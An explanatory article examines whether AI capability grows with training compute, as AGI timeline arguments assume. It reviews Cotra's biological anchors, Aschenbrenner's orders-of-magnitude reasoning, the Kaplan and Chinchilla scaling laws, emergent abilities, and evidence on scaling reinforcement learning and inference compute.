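# Do frontier AI releases show that capability grows with compute, as AGI timeline arguments assume?

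## The assumption that more compute brings AGI closer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Many forecasts of its arrival start from compute, the amount of calculation used to build and run an AI system. Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute behind their largest systems several-fold every year, while those systems have gone from labelling simple images to writing software. Forecasters who expect AGI soon usually link these trends by assuming that each large increase in compute brings a gain in general ability, and that these gains are regular enough to project forward.

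### Compute and the stages of training

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that works from outside the companies, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3 × 10^23 FLOP and training GPT-4 (2023) took 2 × 10^25. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26.

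A language model such as GPT-4 is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by trial and error. In an example from the blog Cold Takes, a speech recognition model receives a recording, guesses the words, and then receives the right answer, millions of times over. A bigger model needs more calculation for each guess, so the computation required for a training run grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

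Developers train AI models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the model's average error on text held back from training, so lower is better. Post-training is everything afterwards, most importantly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

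"Training compute" means the FLOP used in both stages of a model's final training run. It leaves out experiment compute, which goes into unreleased research runs, and inference compute, which a finished model uses when someone runs it, including for any long reasoning before an answer. An article by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind lists further omissions, such as the compute used to generate artificial training text with other models. According to the same article, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, so the size of a run then reflected fairly uniform methods. It now covers a more mixed set.

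Laboratories had several reasons to expect larger runs to yield better models. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that researchers had proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once people could run them on far more compute. Researchers also found that pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, a regularity known as a scaling law. Lower loss suggests greater ability, because a model that predicts the next line of a proof or a program well has to capture some of the mathematics or logic behind it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly describes AI development in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as building a large computer, pretraining a predictor on a great deal of data, then using RL and other techniques to draw out the abilities already latent in it.

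### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the timeline argument runs as follows.

1. The compute of the largest training runs grows several-fold a year and will keep doing so for some years.
2. Pretraining loss falls predictably as compute grows.
3. General capability rises as loss falls.
4. The compute that AGI requires lies within the range that developers will soon reach.

Growth in compute is the best measured of these. Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by that measure when released, grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9) after roughly 2018. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated in November 2026, reports growth of five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase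 over that period is a factor of about 10,000.

The trend fits the known models reasonably well. Starting from GPT-3 and multiplying by four each year gives 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release in March 2023, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But this check is made in hindsight, and a forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have estimated growth of anywhere from three to seven times a year. By March 2023, the training runs implied by those two rates differ in size by about tenfold.

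Controlled experiments can test whether loss falls as compute grows. The link from loss to capability is harder to establish, because nobody has a formula that predicts a model's skills from its loss. Pachocki, who considers loss the best single measure of progress, concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. No experiment on existing models can settle the last premise, which concerns how much compute AGI needs. Forecasters have to estimate that by comparison with something else, and the two best-known versions of the argument use very different comparisons.

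### Cotra: the brain as a yardstick

In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. The report also estimates when a project could afford that much compute. Cotra forecast TAI rather than AGI, and defined it as a model whose many running copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

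The key assumption, in Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter, is that a machine-learning model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. Most of the weight in Cotra's estimate falls on a formula for the cost of training such a network:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much subjective time it takes to determine whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K·P^α is the number of such horizons that training needs; it rises with the number of parameters, P, at a rate Cotra took from theory and scaling experiments. Cotra centred F on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P on about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses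 in a brain.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn everything it needs from next-word prediction, it gets feedback almost at once and H is about a second. If it has to learn skills such as running a multi-year project by practicing them, H could be years. Because H multiplies everything else, changing it moves the median requirement from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

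Cotra then spread her belief over several anchors. The weights and medians below follow Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What it equates with training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
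| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Grok 4's training run used a twentieth of the compute in the lifetime anchor and nearly eight orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon anchor, though better algorithms since 2020 close part of that gap.

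To estimate when the required compute would become affordable, Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a rounded median of 2050.

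Small changes in the inputs move that date a long way. In 2022, Cotra shortened her own median to 2040. By contrast, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept her compute requirements but used expert forecasters' median views on hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and got a date around 2090. A reviewer commenting on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, defended the framework as assuming very little, since someone who believes data is the real bottleneck can simply raise the compute requirement. The arithmetic allows this, but growth in compute is then only weak evidence about the date, and the forecast depends almost entirely on what that person already believed about data.

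### Aschenbrenner: counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses earlier models rather than the brain as the point of comparison. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-2 (2019) with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner then counts the orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and asks how many more will follow by the end of 2027.

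Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the old result with a tenth of the compute, a developer who uses as much compute as before gets the benefit of ten times as much.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
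|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Since the two totals are similar, Aschenbrenner expects a second jump of similar size, which would take models from the level of a high-school student to that of experts with doctorates or beyond. The essay defines AGI as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Its headline rates, half an order of magnitude a year from compute and half from algorithms, give only four orders of magnitude in four years, so its best guess of five depends on compute growing near the top of its range.

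The table omits a third ingredient, "unhobbling". Aschenbrenner uses the term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has: training on human feedback, prompting it to reason step by step, giving it tools, and letting it work for longer. One of the essay's examples comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. GPT-4's success rate on a set of multi-step tasks rose from 5% for the base model to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with better post-training and surrounding software. Aschenbrenner estimates that unhobbling contributes roughly as much as compute or algorithms, but says it is hard to measure on the same scale. The forecast therefore depends less on compute than the name of its method, "counting the OOMs", implies, because up to a third of the expected progress, perhaps more, comes from changes that need little extra training compute.

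Aschenbrenner also described how the whole projection could fail. Developers were running out of internet text, and repeating the same text yields rapidly diminishing returns, so more compute might stop lowering loss unless someone found new kinds of training data. He guessed that the labs would succeed, but allowed for "a very real chance things stall out".

### What "proportional" means

Hardly anyone believes that capability grows in strict proportion to compute, though people sometimes say it does. If it did, the 10,000-fold increase in compute since 2020 would have made models 10,000 times as capable. On most tests that would make no sense, since a score out of 100 cannot grow 10,000-fold.

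The usual meaning is logarithmic:

capability = a + b × log(compute)

Here a and b are constants, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP therefore adds no more than going from 10^24 to 10^25 did, although it takes ten times as much additional compute. Steady progress then requires compute to grow exponentially, and if compute grew by only a fixed amount each year, progress would keep slowing.

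Whether capability appears to grow by fixed amounts or by fixed multiples depends partly on how it is measured. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rises by a certain number of points a year. METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 50% of the time, grows by doubling. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, it might also multiply the time horizon by a fixed factor. Both patterns are compatible with the timeline argument.

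Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the logarithmic relation because he infers that equal numbers of orders of magnitude of compute produce equal jumps in capability. It also assumes that these jumps stay equal in a sense that matters for real work, but "preschooler to high-schooler" is not a unit of measurement that could show this. Cotra's argument depends on the weaker assumption that training a transformative model becomes possible at some level of compute. Her estimate could hold even if progress toward that level were uneven or barely visible. Neither argument requires capability to double when compute doubles.

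### Three versions of the claim

In the claim that capability grows with compute, "compute" can mean the amount used in a single training run, effective compute, or all the compute a laboratory uses. The evidence bears differently on each version of the claim.

In the run-size version of this assumption, a model's training compute predicts how capable it is. Evidence against it would be smaller runs repeatedly producing better models than larger ones, or large gains between models whose runs were nearly the same size. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 appears to be an example of the second kind. At its high setting, it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The o1 score also benefits from longer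 thinking when the model answers, which uses inference compute and isn't counted in the size of the run. This example is consistent with a milder version of the assumption, that a bigger run gives a better model if the training recipe stays the same. Scaling experiments test that milder version, but laboratories change their recipes all the time.

The effective-compute version of the claim allows for the changes, so it is consistent with a small model beating a larger, older one if better methods explain the difference. But the claim becomes circular if analysts infer algorithmic efficiency from how capable the new models are, because effective compute will then match capability whatever happens. Testing the claim requires measuring efficiency separately, for example by training old and new designs side by side. It would then fail if models with equal effective compute differed widely in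 ability, or if the efficiency gain had no stable value. Aschenbrenner's essay contains hints of the second problem. He credits one improved training recipe with a gain of about three times at the scale of GPT-3 and more at larger scales, so the multiplier depends on the size of the run it multiplies.

The total-compute version of the assumption applies to laboratories rather than single models. A company with more chips can run more experiments, discover better methods, generate more training data and run its models for longer on each problem. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025, roughly half of it served users and half went to research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the runs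 that produced released models used only a small part of the company's compute.

It would count against this version if AI progressed rapidly for long periods while total compute stayed flat, or if laboratories with little compute kept up with those that had much more. The link between compute and capability already looks loose when companies are compared. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put Meta's AI laboratory at the equivalent of about 1.0 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic at 1.2 million, with error ranges that overlap heavily. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) nevertheless counts Anthropic as one of the two leading companies and judges that Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. Compute on that scale is evidently not enough to produce such a model, but it may still be necessary, and growth in the industry's total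 compute could still drive its progress over time.

The same result can therefore be evidence against one version of the assumption and for another. If a model trained with little compute beats one trained with much more, that is evidence against using the size of a training run to predict capability. But if the method behind the smaller run came out of thousands of compute-intensive experiments, the result is also evidence that total compute matters.

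### AGI during the build-out, or much later

The logarithmic relation makes the present decade stand out in AGI forecasts. In an addendum to the same chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that forecasters should start with their uncertainty about how many orders of magnitude AGI requires, then convert that into years. Effective compute is now growing far faster than it did before or, in his view, than it can afterwards.

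Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. Aschenbrenner's essay projects growth of five orders of magnitude in four years, or 1.25 a year, which gives each year a 12.5% chance of AGI. If growth then slowed to the pace of Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, which the essay puts at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, the chance would fall to 1 to 1.5% a year. The most likely dates for AGI therefore all fall during the compute build-out, and if it doesn't arrive then, it may take decades.

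Aschenbrenner gives three reasons to expect the drop. Spending on a single computing cluster can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but beyond about a trillion it is limited by the size of the economy, which grows some 2% a year. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. Algorithmic progress has depended on a rapid influx of money and researchers, which has to level off, though Aschenbrenner calls this the least certain of the three reasons. Second Thoughts describes a similar one-time increase in the supply of AI computing, which has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 by drawing on a huge chip industry, factories that could switch to AI chips, and vast amounts of digital text, all of which already existed.

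Growth in AI compute shows some slowing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that runs might stop getting longer after 2027. But Epoch AI also estimates that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute can keep growing faster than the total if they take a larger share. And 2.5-fold a year is still about 0.4 orders of magnitude, several times the pace of Moore's law. On these figures, compute growth looks more likely to slow gradually than to drop suddenly.

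Growth in training compute has slowed before, around 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning used only a fraction of the hardware already available, and that growth became harder once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Compute still grew about fourfold a year after that.

How much a slowdown in chips would slow AI progress depends on where better algorithms come from. If they come mainly from large experiments, algorithmic progress slows along with the hardware, and AGI is as unlikely in any given year after the build-out as Aschenbrenner suggests. If researchers can find them with modest compute, or if AI systems do enough of the research to make up for fewer people entering the field, effective compute could keep growing well after the build-out ends.

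## What controlled scaling experiments measure

The premise that pretraining loss falls predictably as compute grows is the easiest of the timeline argument's four premises to test. Researchers train a series of models with the same method but different amounts of compute, then compare their losses. They have since run similar experiments on reinforcement learning and on the compute a model uses while answering, where the returns are less well understood.

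### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, led the experiments that made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law: multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplied the loss by the same smaller factor, wherever one started. When the team split the compute in the best way between model size and data, the fitted law was

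L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. With an exponent that small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11% and a hundred times lowers it by 21%. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered; the ratio of its width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of their range, but pointed out that the curve has to flatten somewhere before the loss reaches zero.

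They also used the law to work out how to spend a larger budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Models in the following years grew accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

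Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that this split was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in several ways. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute and varied the size of the model. For each compute budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't learn enough and one that is too large sees too little text. Every method gave roughly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan's team reduced the size of the training updates on the same schedule in every run, whatever its length, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

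To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where Gopher scored 60.0%. On 62 harder tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. A few smaller changes, including a better optimiser, account for some of the difference, but a forecast based on compute alone would have given the two models equal scores. The scaling law describes what compute can achieve when developers use it efficiently, which the leading laboratories had not done for two years.

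### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. A and B set how large these errors are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

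Entering the sizes of the two DeepMind models into the loss formula gives a predicted loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.06 before rounding. Chinchilla scored nearly eight percentage points higher on MMLU, so a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in benchmark performance.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer always chooses the best split, both kinds of extra error shrink together, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the rate: the reducible loss, meaning everything above E, is proportional to

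C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Chinchilla's exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about half.

The exponents are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, imply slightly better returns to compute. The table starts from Chinchilla and treats its split as the best one.

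| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss left, original fit | Total loss, original fit | Reducible loss left, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1.94 | 100% |
| 10× | 70% | 1.86 | 66% |
| 100× | 49% | 1.81 | 44% |
| 1,000× | 35% | 1.78 | 29% |
| 10,000× | 24% | 1.75 | 19% |

The refit also raises E, the floor on loss, from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement. The original formula puts Chinchilla about 0.25 above the floor, and the corrected one puts it only about 0.16 above.

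Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the drop in total loss shrinks each time, from 0.07 to 0.05 to 0.04 to 0.03. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires a logarithmic relation, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. These results support that relation only if each 30% cut in reducible loss adds the same amount of capability, however little loss remains. If capability instead rose in proportion to the fall in total loss, each tenfold increase would add less than the one before.

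The law is also hard to reproduce without thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With four combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a rough law appeared, and with 256, an accurate one. Smooth scaling therefore describes the best loss a method can reach, and a badly tuned run can have a much higher loss. They found larger models easier to tune, which is reassuring for anyone planning an expensive run, but they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models.

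Such extrapolation spans a large range of compute. Chinchilla's training run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took nearly 1,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at Chinchilla's scale. They also noticed a slight bend in their curve, so fits to the smallest models and fits to the largest gave different projections.

### From loss to test scores

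Loss matters to developers because of its connection to performance on tasks. There is good evidence that the two are linked when the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. If that holds, a model's loss determines its capabilities in principle, but developers still need a way to predict one from the other.

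Loss often fails to predict performance on individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one corpus looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code.

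Some of this irregularity is an artifact of the experiments. One reading-comprehension test, BoolQ, showed no trend in one group's models and a visible trend in another's, apparently because the first group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports much better results from predicting accuracy directly from training compute, without using the loss. If developers hold the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in compute. Part of the disagreement between these findings comes from the choice of benchmarks. A benchmark usually becomes popular because models are making progress on it, whereas the 46 tasks included many on which small models were still guessing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language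 Model Capabilities* (2026), in its literature review, also describes accuracy as often following simple laws under controlled conditions, but says that predicting task performance from loss is generally noisier and less reliable.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 existing public models instead of training new ones. A small number of underlying abilities accounted for the models' scores across benchmarks, and model families differed only in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. Simple tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would do at agentic tasks. These results are close to the effective-compute version of the claim, because compute predicts capability within a family, but comparing families requires adjusting for how efficiently each uses compute. The analysis is not a controlled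 experiment, though. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites work showing that training on test-like tasks can make such relationships look more predictable than they are and can confound them with the model's release date.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Performance on some tasks barely improves over a wide range of model sizes, then improves rapidly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. This makes AGI timelines more uncertain, because an ability that AGI needs might appear without warning, or might fail to appear even when loss has fallen as expected.

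Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time, independently, scores 0.6%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. A metric that gives partial credit would show steady improvement instead of a sudden jump.

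*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not others. One explanation for the rest involves chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs changed gradually, so a researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement depending on luck. The split appeared even when the team used a continuous measure of error.

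*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) begins to explain how capabilities emerge. It describes experiments on Pythia, a set of open research models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. Capabilities appeared abruptly when a model learned particular attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next one.

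The models tested are thousands of times smaller than current ones, so it is very uncertain whether large models behave the same way. If they do, the average over many training runs is predictable, but the result of any one run depends partly on chance, and a developer can afford only one run at the largest scale. Ruan's results are more encouraging for forecasters. Several abilities that others had classed as emergent rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, and small models were enough to predict them.

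### Inference compute and RL compute

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts that extended the idea of scaling beyond pretraining. They plotted accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, against the compute used for RL and the compute o1 used to think before answering, respectively. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but according to Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), each axis is logarithmic and covers roughly a hundredfold increase. In both charts the points lie close to a straight line. A similar chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

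A straight line on such a chart can't go on forever, because no score exceeds 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that the line is usually the middle of an S-shaped curve, between scores of about 20% and 80%.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that open models' accuracy rose with the logarithm of inference compute and then levelled off. This happened early on easy school-level problems and much later on AIME and graduate-level science questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 60 AIME problems, with reasoning limits ranging from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Additional tokens helped less and less, and accuracy fell beyond 12,000.

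The most thorough public experiment on RL compute comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps they measured how often the model solved these. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

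R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. (A and B here have nothing to do with the constants in Chinchilla's formula.)

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the forecast, and the match was similar for a larger model.

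But different methods had different ceilings. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that extra compute could not have produced under the old setup. Other popular adjustments changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling but left the ceiling about the same. Some methods that looked better at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones.

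The starting model matters as much as the RL method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that the larger model in these experiments matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that vary pretraining and RL together, and finds that the amount of pretraining changes the shape of the later RL curve. A single figure for a model's training compute therefore combines pretraining and RL compute even though their returns are quite different.

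Recent results also show that a ceiling is hard to predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL for 200 steps and fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly identical over that range. The team then kept training until the compute had almost doubled. A version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Meta has reported straight-line gains in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark, but on this evidence such gains could occur either far below a ceiling or fairly close to one.

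### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. Because compute is on a logarithmic axis, half the slope means the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The o3 chart fits this estimate, as accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

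Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier estimates suggested that a similar gain would need about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of orders of magnitude for RL gives six, so a gain the size of a GPT generation would need roughly a million times more RL compute.

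Ord argues that RL produced such large gains in 2024 and 2025 because it started from very little compute. If RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, a tenfold increase in RL raised total training compute by only about a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which xAI's launch chart suggested was already true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. Ord concluded that developers would soon be unable to scale up RL without large increases in total training compute. They could still let models think for longer, but that would take more compute every time someone used the model. He warned that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

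Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference compute is often the more efficient choice for problems that a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it objects that Ord's 10,000-fold figure relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slope. The RL recipe that Khatri and colleagues developed had a slope more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used method, on comparable tests, although at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. Doubling the slope would halve the number of orders of magnitude required, reducing Ord's figure from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

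Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with an OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another in December. The later model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. It adds that benchmarks may overstate the capability of the small, cheap models behind part of this trend.

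Ord's point about the low starting base is the most secure part of his argument because it rests on arithmetic, not on the slope of a chart. Epoch AI had similarly calculated in *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year and could then grow only about fourfold a year. That would slow one source of progress, but RL could still improve through better methods and training tasks.

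The millionfold figure is much weaker because it multiplies several rough ratios together and applies a slope measured on one mathematics competition to the broad improvement between GPT generations. Khatri's results do not clearly support the optimistic view either. A better training recipe can make performance rise faster with compute, but performance under a fixed recipe eventually levels off, which is a stricter limit than in Ord's calculation, where it keeps rising in a straight line.

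### Why a regular curve does not measure general ability

These experiments support the milder form of the run-size claim. When the method and data stay the same and the settings are well tuned, more pretraining compute lowers loss by a predictable amount. More RL compute raises success on problems like those in training, up to a limit. Changing the method can matter as much as a large increase in compute, as Chinchilla and the precision fix showed.

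Gains from RL vary in how well they generalize. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The team's forecasts of further gains were also more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning. More correct answers in training therefore don't, by themselves, show how much of the improvement will carry over to other work.

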